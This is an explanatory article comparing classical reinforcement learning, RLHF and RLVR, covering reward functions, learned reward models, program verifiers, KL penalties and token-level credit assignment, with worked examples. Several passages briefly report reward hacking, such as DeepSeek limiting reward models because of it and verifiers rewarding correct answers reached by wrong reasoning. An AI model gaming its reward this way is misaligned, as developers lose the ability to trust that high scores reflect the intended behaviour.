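# How classical reinforcement learning, RLHF and RLVR differ: reward source, state transitions and reward timing

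## What are the three settings, and how do they differ at a glance?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. For decades, researchers typically used RL to train an agent in an environment, such as a program that plays a video game or a controller that keeps a room at the right temperature. In 2019, researchers first used a form of RL on language models, the systems behind chatbots.

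That form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer and returns the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT and describes RLVR as the newest type, suited to fields where such a program exists.

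Classical RL, RLHF and RLVR share most of their mathematics. They differ in who or what sets the reward, whether an action changes the situation the learner faces next, and when the reward arrives. The main difficulty may also differ. In classical RL, it is often exploration, or trying uncertain actions to find better ones. In RLHF, where the reward is learned, it may be over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality people wanted stalls or falls. In RLVR, where a checker sets the reward, it may be task generalisation, or whether practice on checkable problems improves anything else.

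### An agent in an environment

The standard model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the agent observes the current state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. Its policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, now usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state with transition probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

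A run of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory, written $\tau$. A complete run from start to finish is an episode, and a sampled episode is a rollout. If $\rho_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, a trajectory of $T$ steps has probability

$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \times \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\, p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\, p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \cdots \times \pi(a_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1})\, p(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}).$$

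The agent controls only the $\pi$ factors. The rest belongs to the environment, and the agent usually does not know it.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Since both the policy and the environment may involve chance, the objective is an average over trajectories, the expected discounted return:

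$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}\, r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\right].$$

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends and favours reaching the goal sooner. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent maximizes only the next reward. When the length of the task is known in advance, $\gamma$ can be 1.

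CartPole, a small control problem that appears in most RL courses, has all of these parts. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the agent must keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the version on the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, all four start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The agent earns +1 for every step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

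The transitions here follow ordinary physics. Lambert's simulation computes the accelerations from a push, uses them to update the velocities, and uses the old velocities to update the positions. A push at step 10 therefore changes the cart's speed at step 11 and its position only at step 12. A bad push may not topple the pole until much later, after the agent has collected several more rewards of +1.

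This simulation is deterministic after the start, so each transition factor in the trajectory formula equals 1 for the state that actually follows. The trajectory's probability therefore depends only on the start and the agent's choices. An untrained agent that pushes left or right with equal probability produces any particular sequence of 20 pushes about once in a million tries. If the pole falls after 20 steps, the return is 20 without discounting, or 18.2 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the episode lasts the full 500 steps, the return is 500 without discounting, or 99.3 with the same discount.

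Now suppose that actions earn rewards but have no influence on what comes next. The problem is then a contextual bandit: see a context, choose one action, receive one reward, start afresh. *Reinforcement Learning* gives online advertising as an example. The context is the page a visitor has open and the action is the advertisement shown. The choice affects whether this visitor clicks, but not which page the next visitor will be reading. With a context $x$ from a collection $D$ and an action $y$, the objective loses its sum over time and its discount factor:

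$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right].$$

*Poly-EPO* (2026), a paper on exploration in reasoning models, gives this formula alongside the full MDP objective and uses it for RLVR, with $x$ as the prompt and $y$ as the model's response. Many RLHF methods make the same simplification, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a guide for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book. The prompts are independent of one another, and the response to one doesn't affect which comes next.

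### A language model is already a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by sampling a token from these probabilities, appending it and repeating the process. Most of what the model can do comes from pretraining, in which developers adjust its weights so that it predicts the next token in text from the web, books and code. In *Lecture 1* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert says pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, with each trillion taking up about 3 to 5 terabytes.

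A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It added George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Part of that further training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. RL usually comes afterwards.

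No extra machinery is necessary to turn such a model into a policy in the RL sense. It already gives a probability for each action in each state, if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens already written. The bandit formula above treats the entire response as one action; the product treats each token as one. Both are in use.

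Two example prompts show how the reward source differs between RLHF and RLVR. The prompt "explain opportunity cost" has many good answers, such as a one-line definition or a story about what else a student could have done with an evening spent at the cinema, and which is better depends on who is asking. In RLHF, a reward model would score the explanation. The prompt "what is the sum of the primes below 20" has one correct answer, 77 (2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19). In RLVR, a verifier would compare the number given with 77.

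### How reward changes the weights

The training methods in all three settings include the policy gradient, a rule for changing the weights so that average reward rises. For the one-step case it reads

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

$\nabla_\theta$ means the list of slopes with respect to every weight, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to nudge the weights to make response $y$ more likely. The reward sets the size of the nudge. In practice, the developer samples responses from the model, scores them, and averages the nudges.

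The logarithm lets us estimate the slope of the average reward by sampling. Average reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of probability times reward, so its slope contains the slope of each probability, which we cannot sample from. But the slope of $\log \pi$ equals the slope of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so we can replace each probability's slope with the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The sum then becomes an average over the model's own responses. The same step works for longer episodes. Lambert's *Lecture 3* takes the logarithm of the trajectory formula, and the terms for the starting state and the transitions drop out of the slope because they do not contain $\theta$. An agent can therefore learn CartPole this way without knowing any mechanics.

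Raw rewards make for noisy updates. A reward of 0.6 is good news on a prompt where the model averages 0.3 and bad news where it averages 0.9. Developers therefore subtract a baseline $b$, a number that may depend on the prompt but not on the response. The expected update stays the same, because the subtracted part averages to zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

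Probabilities always sum to 1, and a constant has no slope.

In the primes prompt, suppose the model answers 77 a quarter of the time, the reward is 1 for 77 and 0 otherwise, and a single weight controls the odds of answering correctly. Without a baseline, the update is 0.75 after a correct response and 0 after a wrong one, for an average of 0.1875. Subtracting a baseline of 0.25, the average reward, changes these updates to 0.5625 and 0.0625. The update after a wrong response is positive because making a wrong answer less likely makes the right one more likely. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance falls from 0.105 to 0.047, so a reliable step needs fewer samples.

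Reward minus average reward is the simplest case of an advantage. In a full MDP the advantage of an action is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from that state under the policy as it stands. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one less.

### Staying close to the starting model

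RL on language models often adds a term that classical RL mostly does without. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of RL, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise the trained policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

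It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy found unlikely. People often call it a distance, though it is not a true one: swapping the two policies generally changes the value. The KL-regularised objective is then

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

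with the divergence averaged over prompts. The number $\beta$, which the developer picks, sets the price of moving.

If we consider only whether a response to the primes prompt answers 77, the reference policy succeeds 25% of the time. Raising that to 90% gives a divergence of about 0.95. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is less than 0.1 while the average reward rises by 0.65, and the best policy under this objective answers 77 more than 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the penalty would exceed the gain, and the best policy answers 77 only about 48% of the time. Limiting the model this way seems counterproductive when the reward is certainly right, but it makes more sense for the opportunity-cost prompt, where a high score may reflect a flaw in the reward model.

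Lambert therefore calls the KL penalty critical in RLHF and reports that RLVR developers often weaken or remove it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, lists the penalty as a feature of language-model RL in general and adds that it reduces exploration. Lambert's narrower claim is safer, so the penalty is better seen as optional in RLVR than as part of its definition.

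### The comparison

The table below is based on Lambert's, which compares standard RL with RLHF on six points. The RLVR column and the last row are additions.

| | Classical RL | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Usually random weights | Pretrained language model, after fine-tuning | Pretrained language model, often after fine-tuning on worked reasoning |
| Reward source | The environment's reward function | A reward model trained on human preferences | A verifier, such as an answer check or unit tests |
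| Transitions | The action helps determine the next state | Typically none between prompts | Typically none between prompts |
| Action | One move, such as a push | A whole response, or one token | A whole response, or one token |
| Reward timing | Often at every step, usually with discounting | Usually once per response, no discounting | Usually once per response, no discounting |
| Horizon | Many steps | Often one step | Often one step |
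| Usual main difficulty | Exploration | Over-optimisation | Task generalisation |

Several 2026 papers support the RLVR column. In *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026), a deterministic verifier assigns a reward at the end of the response. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also places the reward at the end of the episode and gives 1 as the typical discount factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes RLVR as the RLHF procedure with two changes: a verifier replaces the reward model, and the fine-tuning stage includes reasoning examples. The last row, unlike the others, is a hypothesis about where problems usually occur, and the evidence for its cells is uneven.

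The first row is a fourth difference, alongside reward source, transitions and timing, and it may explain as much as any of them. A classical agent typically begins with random behaviour. In CartPole, even random pushes earn +1 per step until the pole falls. A language model with random weights would rarely earn any reward. If it picked evenly among 100,000 possible tokens, it would produce a given token such as "77" about once in 100,000 attempts, and it would practically never write a readable paragraph about opportunity cost. Pretraining removes most of that problem before RL begins. It also gives the model abilities that RL could damage, which is why a reference policy is useful here and would be pointless for an untrained CartPole agent.

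These are typical cases, and exceptions are not unusual. RLHF can be used without a language model, as in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using human comparisons of short clips of play. The states and transitions were those of an ordinary game. Choosing which advertisement to show is classical RL, but the choice does not affect the next state. Chess normally gives a reward only at the end of the game, just as a verifier does at the end of a response, while some language-model training rewards intermediate steps. Classical RL can also have deterministic transitions, as text generation does. CartPole's physics is deterministic, for example, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists deterministic transitions among the differences from classical RL.

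A single model's training can combine methods from different columns. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, went through fine-tuning on about a million examples, then training on about a million preference pairs, then RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts. According to Lambert, the last stage of the recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mixed verifiable rewards with preference reward models, so even a single run can combine RLHF and RLVR.

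## Who or what decides the reward?

People decide what counts as success in all three settings, but they rarely score the learner's behaviour themselves. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero produced 512 responses at each of its 10,400 training steps, according to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That is about 5.3 million responses, some of them thousands of tokens long, so an automatic procedure has to do the scoring. People may write this procedure as a formula, train it on their own comparisons, or build it around an answer they already know.

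### A reward function that somebody wrote

In classical RL, the reward function is part of the environment. CartPole's simulator, for example, returns a reward of +1 at each step, together with the cart's new position and the pole's new angle. Lambert's textbook chapter *Training Overview* describes the reward in standard RL as a static part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. This is a convention for setting up the problem, since a programmer chose the +1 and could instead have included a penalty for drifting away from the centre.

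The agent learns about this function only by acting. After each step, it receives one number for the action it took in the state it was in. It has no access to the formula, so to find out what the other push would have earned, it has to reach a similar state again and push the other way. The policy gradient works under these limits because it doesn't need the slope of the reward. Some classical methods assume more access. For example, a chess program that knows the rules can work out how a line of moves ends without playing it.

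Language-model training is easier in this respect because a developer can reuse the same prompt as often as necessary and score a different response each time. DeepSeek, for example, scored 16 responses per question.

A reward formula is easy to write when the goal is to keep a pole upright. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example, a robot that should scramble an egg. The formula would have to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and if it is simple and only roughly captures the goal, the robot can often score well without doing what people want. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, though, so the paper proposes learning the reward from human judgements.

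### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because they found that people compare two things more consistently than they score one. The policy gradient needs a number for each response, however. The usual way to get from one to the other is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each item $i$ a strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ then gives

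$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

In RLHF, a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$ supplies the scores. As Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, developers usually start from a language model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the training loss is

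$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big).$$

Making the average loss as small as possible is the same as making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to an explanation of opportunity cost that uses the evening at the cinema, and 0.2 to a one-line definition. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 0.73 probability that a labeller will prefer the cinema explanation. If the labeller does, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller prefers the definition, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the score difference down nearly three times as strongly as it would otherwise have pushed it up (0.73 against 0.27). If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer the cinema explanation, the average loss is lowest when the difference is almost exactly 1.

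The score difference therefore reflects how many people would prefer a response, not how much better they think it is. Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss based on the strength of each preference. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability and the same loss. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the training data doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. A score of 1.2 may belong to a good answer or to the better of two poor ones. This causes little trouble when comparing responses to the same prompt, because subtracting a baseline for that prompt removes the arbitrary offset.

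### Learned rewards in Atari and in InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues tested learned rewards on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare them. The reward model predicted a reward for every step, and the sum of these rewards over a clip was its Bradley–Terry score. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so if one clip scores 1 point higher than the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers it is 0.71 instead of 0.73, and this probability can never exceed 0.95.

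They also had to stop the environment from revealing the goal in other ways. An episode that ends when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad, so they removed such endings. They removed a penalty for large torques from the robotics rewards because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots came close to agents that trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, with 5,500 human comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a standard algorithm that used the true score, apparently because people rewarded progress towards passing a car. Each of these human-feedback results comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed,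 with 900 comparisons collected in under an hour.

These tasks still had many steps and state transitions, so a learned reward does not turn a task into a bandit problem.

The bandit form came with language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT. About 40 contractors did most of the human work. The first step was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. RL then used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Each episode was one prompt, one response and one score. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter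 GPT-3.

The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so on many pairs there was no shared preference for a reward model to learn. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose comparisons they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. A reward model therefore predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would have.

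The researchers also influenced the reward through their instructions to labellers. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, they told labellers to put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and themselves, rather than human values in general.

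### Checking the answer

For the primes prompt, the verifier needs a few lines of code and the correct answer, 77. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box using a typesetting command. When the response is complete, the verifier searches for the box and returns a reward of 1 if its contents match 77.

Such a program can make two kinds of error. A response that writes "seventy-seven" in the box is correct but earns nothing unless the program can convert words to numbers. A response that counts 15 as a prime and omits 2 and 13 also arrives at 77, and it earns the full reward. Better parsing reduces the first kind of error. DeepSeek, for example, used a symbolic mathematics library to compare expressions when it selected correct answers for fine-tuning. Parsing doesn't reduce the second kind, because the program never checks the reasoning.

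For code, the verifier can instead run tests. Suppose the prompt asks for a function that adds up the primes below $n$. The verifier runs the function on inputs with known results, such as 0 for $n = 2$, 17 for $n = 10$ and 77 for $n = 20$. A function that checks only odd numbers misses the prime 2 and returns 0, 15 and 75, so it passes one test out of three. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, describes two ways to score this. The common one gives a reward only if every test passes, so this function earns 0. The other gives partial credit, so it earns one third.

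Many different functions would pass all three tests, which is why the rewards are called "verifiable". Lambert says he and his colleagues first planned to call the method RL with ground truth rewards, but a checkable task doesn't need a single correct answer.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the term RLVR. Their verifier returned 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent to a reward of 1 with a KL penalty one tenth as large. Their training set had 29,946 prompts (Lambert's textbook puts it at about 10,000, but the paper gives an exact breakdown):

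- 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems and 7,500 harder ones, for which the program extracted the answer and compared it with the known one.
- 14,973 instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit.

Exactly half of the prompts therefore tested whether the response met a constraint. A program that counts words can confirm that an explanation of opportunity cost stays under 50 words, but the explanation may still be wrong.

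Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward. On grade-school mathematics, the verifiable reward alone worked better, and the combination made the results noisier. The reward model was still useful as the starting point for the network that estimates expected reward during training.

### The rewards behind DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used different rewards at different stages. It trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without fine-tuning it first, using two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was based on answer matching for mathematics and test cases for code. The format reward was given when the model put its reasoning between two tags. If each is worth 1 point, a correct answer with tags earns 2 and a wrong answer with tags earns 1. The format reward matters mostly at the start, because DeepSeek's algorithm compares each response with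 the average of the 16 responses to the same question. Once all 16 use the tags, the format point no longer affects the comparison.

DeepSeek chose not to use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen reward hacking with such models in large training runs, and because retraining them takes more computing power.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. The first RL stage then added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This reward made the model perform slightly worse, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read. A program computes this reward, but it reflects a human preference rather than correctness.

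The second RL stage kept the rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and added two reward models for general prompts. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the whole response, including the reasoning. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 preference pairs and scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. DeepSeek used the rewards from both models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, again because of reward hacking.

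Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, produced the labels for the helpfulness model. It judged each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs with a clear difference. *DeepSeek-R1* describes its reward models as meant to capture human preferences, but these labels are a language model's estimate of those preferences.

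### AI feedback, judges and rubrics

Researchers call this practice AI feedback. It keeps the comparisons and reward model of RLHF but replaces the human labeller with a language model. In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) say that AI feedback greatly reduces the cost of annotation but introduces its own biases. A language model may favour a response because of its position in the prompt or because it resembles the model's own writing. DeepSeek's random ordering addresses the position bias, but asking the same model four times does not remove a preference it shows every time, such as one for writing like its own.

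A developer can also skip the reward model and have a language model judge responses. The judge receives instructions, the prompt and one or more responses, and returns a verdict, often with an explanation. Sources disagree about how well this works. Lambert writes that such judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests of reward-model quality. Pan and colleagues consider judges preferable for tasks that demand robust generalisation, and criticise conventional reward models for giving a single score without reasons. Both sources are overviews of other people's work and emphasise different qualities, so both may be right.

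The judge has a narrower task when it also receives the correct answer. This kind of judge, a reference-based verifier, could accept "the primes add up to seventy-seven", which simple matching would reject. DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 a question, a reference answer and a response, and asked for an analysis followed by "correct" or "incorrect". The instructions told it to assess the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so it could in principle catch the response that counted 15 as a prime. However, DeepSeek used this judge to select fine-tuning data, not to provide a reward during RL.

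When a prompt has no reference answer, a rubric can list what a good response should contain. The criteria for an explanation of opportunity cost might be that it mentions the best alternative given up, includes an example, and doesn't treat the price paid as the whole cost. People still choose the criteria, as they do when they write unit tests, but a model has to judge whether a response meets each one. The reward is a weighted total of those judgments.

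Training for current models combines several of these reward sources. In *Lecture 5*, Lambert calls the clean distinction between RLHF and RLVR "pedagogical, but in practice rare", since RL training now uses mixed rewards and rubrics. One of his examples is Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA released in December 2025 after supervised fine-tuning, RLVR in several environments, and RLHF.

Other recent recipes add specialist models as a further source of reward. For MiMo-V2-Flash, also from December 2025, Xiaomi trained a specialist for each field, such as mathematics or code. The final model then wrote its own responses, and the specialists provided a reward for every token. In *Training Overview*, Lambert lists Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, all from 2026, as using the same technique with nine or more specialists each. The specialists themselves go through extensive RL, so a verifier's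 reward can influence the final model indirectly.

### What each source measures, costs and gets wrong

| Reward source | What it measures | Suitable tasks | What people provide | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward function | A quantity the environment can compute | Games, control, simulated robotics | One formula per task | The formula omits part of the aim |
| Reward model, human labels | Which response labellers would prefer | Almost any prompt | Many comparisons | Labellers disagree; the model predicts them wrongly |
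| AI feedback or model judge | Which response a language model prefers, or how well it meets a rubric | Almost any prompt | Instructions or criteria | Position bias, preference for its own style |
| Reference-based model verifier | Agreement with a known answer | Questions with a known answer but free wording | A reference answer per prompt | The judge misreads the response or the reference |
| Program as verifier | Whether the answer or output passes a check | Mathematics, code, precise instructions | An answer or a set of tests per prompt | Rejects unusual wording; accepts a right answer from wrong reasoning |

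The cost of a label depends heavily on what the labeller has to look at. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage of the time. The total, less than a cent per comparison, still exceeded the roughly $25 of computing for one Atari run. Reading and ranking several long answers takes much more time, but each ranking yields several pairwise comparisons. InstructGPT's 33,000 ranked prompts correspond to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

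Running a program on one more response takes very little computation, but somebody has to prepare each prompt. DeepSeek collected 7,655 competitive programming problems whose official tests were not public. It had a language model write programs that generate test cases, discarded any test that a known correct solution failed, and picked tests that exposed known incorrect solutions. A reward that comes from running code may therefore still depend on tests that a language model helped create.

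The errors are also hard to compare. Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement between labellers, but not a bias they share. A trained reward model will give the same undeserved score every time it is given the same response, and a faulty verifier is just as consistent. The 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models was measured against people who agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so it is unclear how many of the misses were mistakes. But a verifier that rejects "seventy-seven" when the correct answer is 77 is plainly wrong, and a programmer can fix it.

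## Does a language model's answer involve state transitions?

A reward model or verifier scores a finished response, but training changes the probability of each token in it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) lists this mismatch among the features that set language-model training apart from classical RL. Because of the mismatch, the same training can be described with either the whole response or a single token as the action. Only the token-level description involves state transitions, with every token causing one. The choice of description doesn't affect how the weights change for the simplest algorithms, but it does for others.

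### One action or many

*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines both descriptions. In the response-level description, a contextual bandit, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the episode ends after one step.

In the token-level MDP, the state is the text so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, and the action is the next token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) completes the definition with a probability for each starting prompt, a reward for each token in each state, and a transition function that appends the chosen token to the text, $f(s, a) = s \mid a$, where the bar means "followed by".

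If the text so far is "2 + 3 + 5 +" and the model generates "7", the next state is "2 + 3 + 5 + 7" with probability 1. The episode ends when the model generates an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

CartPole's transitions are deterministic too, but a CartPole agent has to learn from experience how a push affects the pole, whereas the effect of appending a token to a text is known in advance. Different sequences of pushes can also bring the cart to nearly the same position and speed. A text contains every token the model has generated, so once two responses differ in one token, they can never reach the same state again.

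Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that this MDP is degenerate because its states are just lists of past actions and because common algorithms split the final reward evenly among the tokens. They see generating tokens as building one large action, and think it is misleading to call it movement through an environment.

### When both descriptions give the same update

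The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the slope of that sum is the sum of the slopes:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

For a sampled response with reward $R$, the bandit update is $(R - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The token-level update gives each token its own weight:

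$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(G_t - b(s_t)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T.$$

$G_t$ is the return from token $t$ onwards. It leaves out earlier rewards because a token cannot affect them.

Now suppose that only the last token earns a reward, so $G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$. Without discounting, $\gamma = 1$ and $G_t = R$ for every token. If the baseline also depends only on the prompt, every token has the weight $R - b(x)$, which we can take outside the sum:

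$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(R - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \big(R - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is the bandit update. If the model answers 77 and the baseline is 0.25, every token in the response has a weight of 0.75, whether it is the "77" at the end or a filler word at the start. The code in Lambert's lecture also does this by adding up the token log-probabilities and multiplying the total by one advantage.

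Discounting would break the equality. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 100 places before the end would get credit for only 37% of the reward. A reward in the middle of the response would also break the equality, because only the tokens before that reward would get credit for it.

A baseline that depends on the partial response changes the weights of individual tokens but not the average update. The proof for prompt baselines also applies here, because the next-token probabilities sum to 1 in every state. The two descriptions then have the same objective and differ only in how noisy each sampled update is.

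### Where the updates differ

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, treats each token as an action that changes the state. It trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy to estimate the value $V(s_t)$ of each partial response. In RLVR with a reward of 1 or 0, this value is the probability that the model will complete the partial response correctly.

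Suppose a response to the primes prompt lists all eight primes correctly, adds them up wrongly and ends with 78. The model's chance of success was 0.25 at the start and 0.9 after the list. With a prompt baseline, every token has a weight of −0.25. With accurate values, we can instead weight each part by how much it changed the chance of success, which gives the list +0.65 and the faulty addition −0.9. These weights still add up to −0.25, but training now makes the correct list more likely even though the response failed.

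PPO usually uses a compromise, generalised advantage estimation:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the change in value at the current token counts, as in the example. At $\lambda = 1$, with one final reward and no discounting, the value terms cancel and leave $R - V(s_t)$, which also appears in *TPPO* (2026), a paper on improving PPO's critic. The first token of the list would then have weight −0.25 and the first token of the addition −0.9. The choice of $\lambda$ matters because the critic can be wrong. If it still estimates a value of 0.25 after the list, the list gets no credit at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 1$, errors in the critic add noise but do not shift the average update. Lambert gives 0.95 as a typical default for $\lambda$.

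The KL penalty can also be applied token by token. PPO implementations usually subtract $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big)$ from the reward of each token. If the trained policy gives a token a probability of 0.5, the reference policy gives it 0.05, and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.23. These penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response in the bandit description. There, the whole sum lowers the weight of every token, so a large penalty on one token also affects the tokens written after it. The token-level return for a later token excludes penalties on earlier ones, which removes some noise from the gradient estimate without changing its average.

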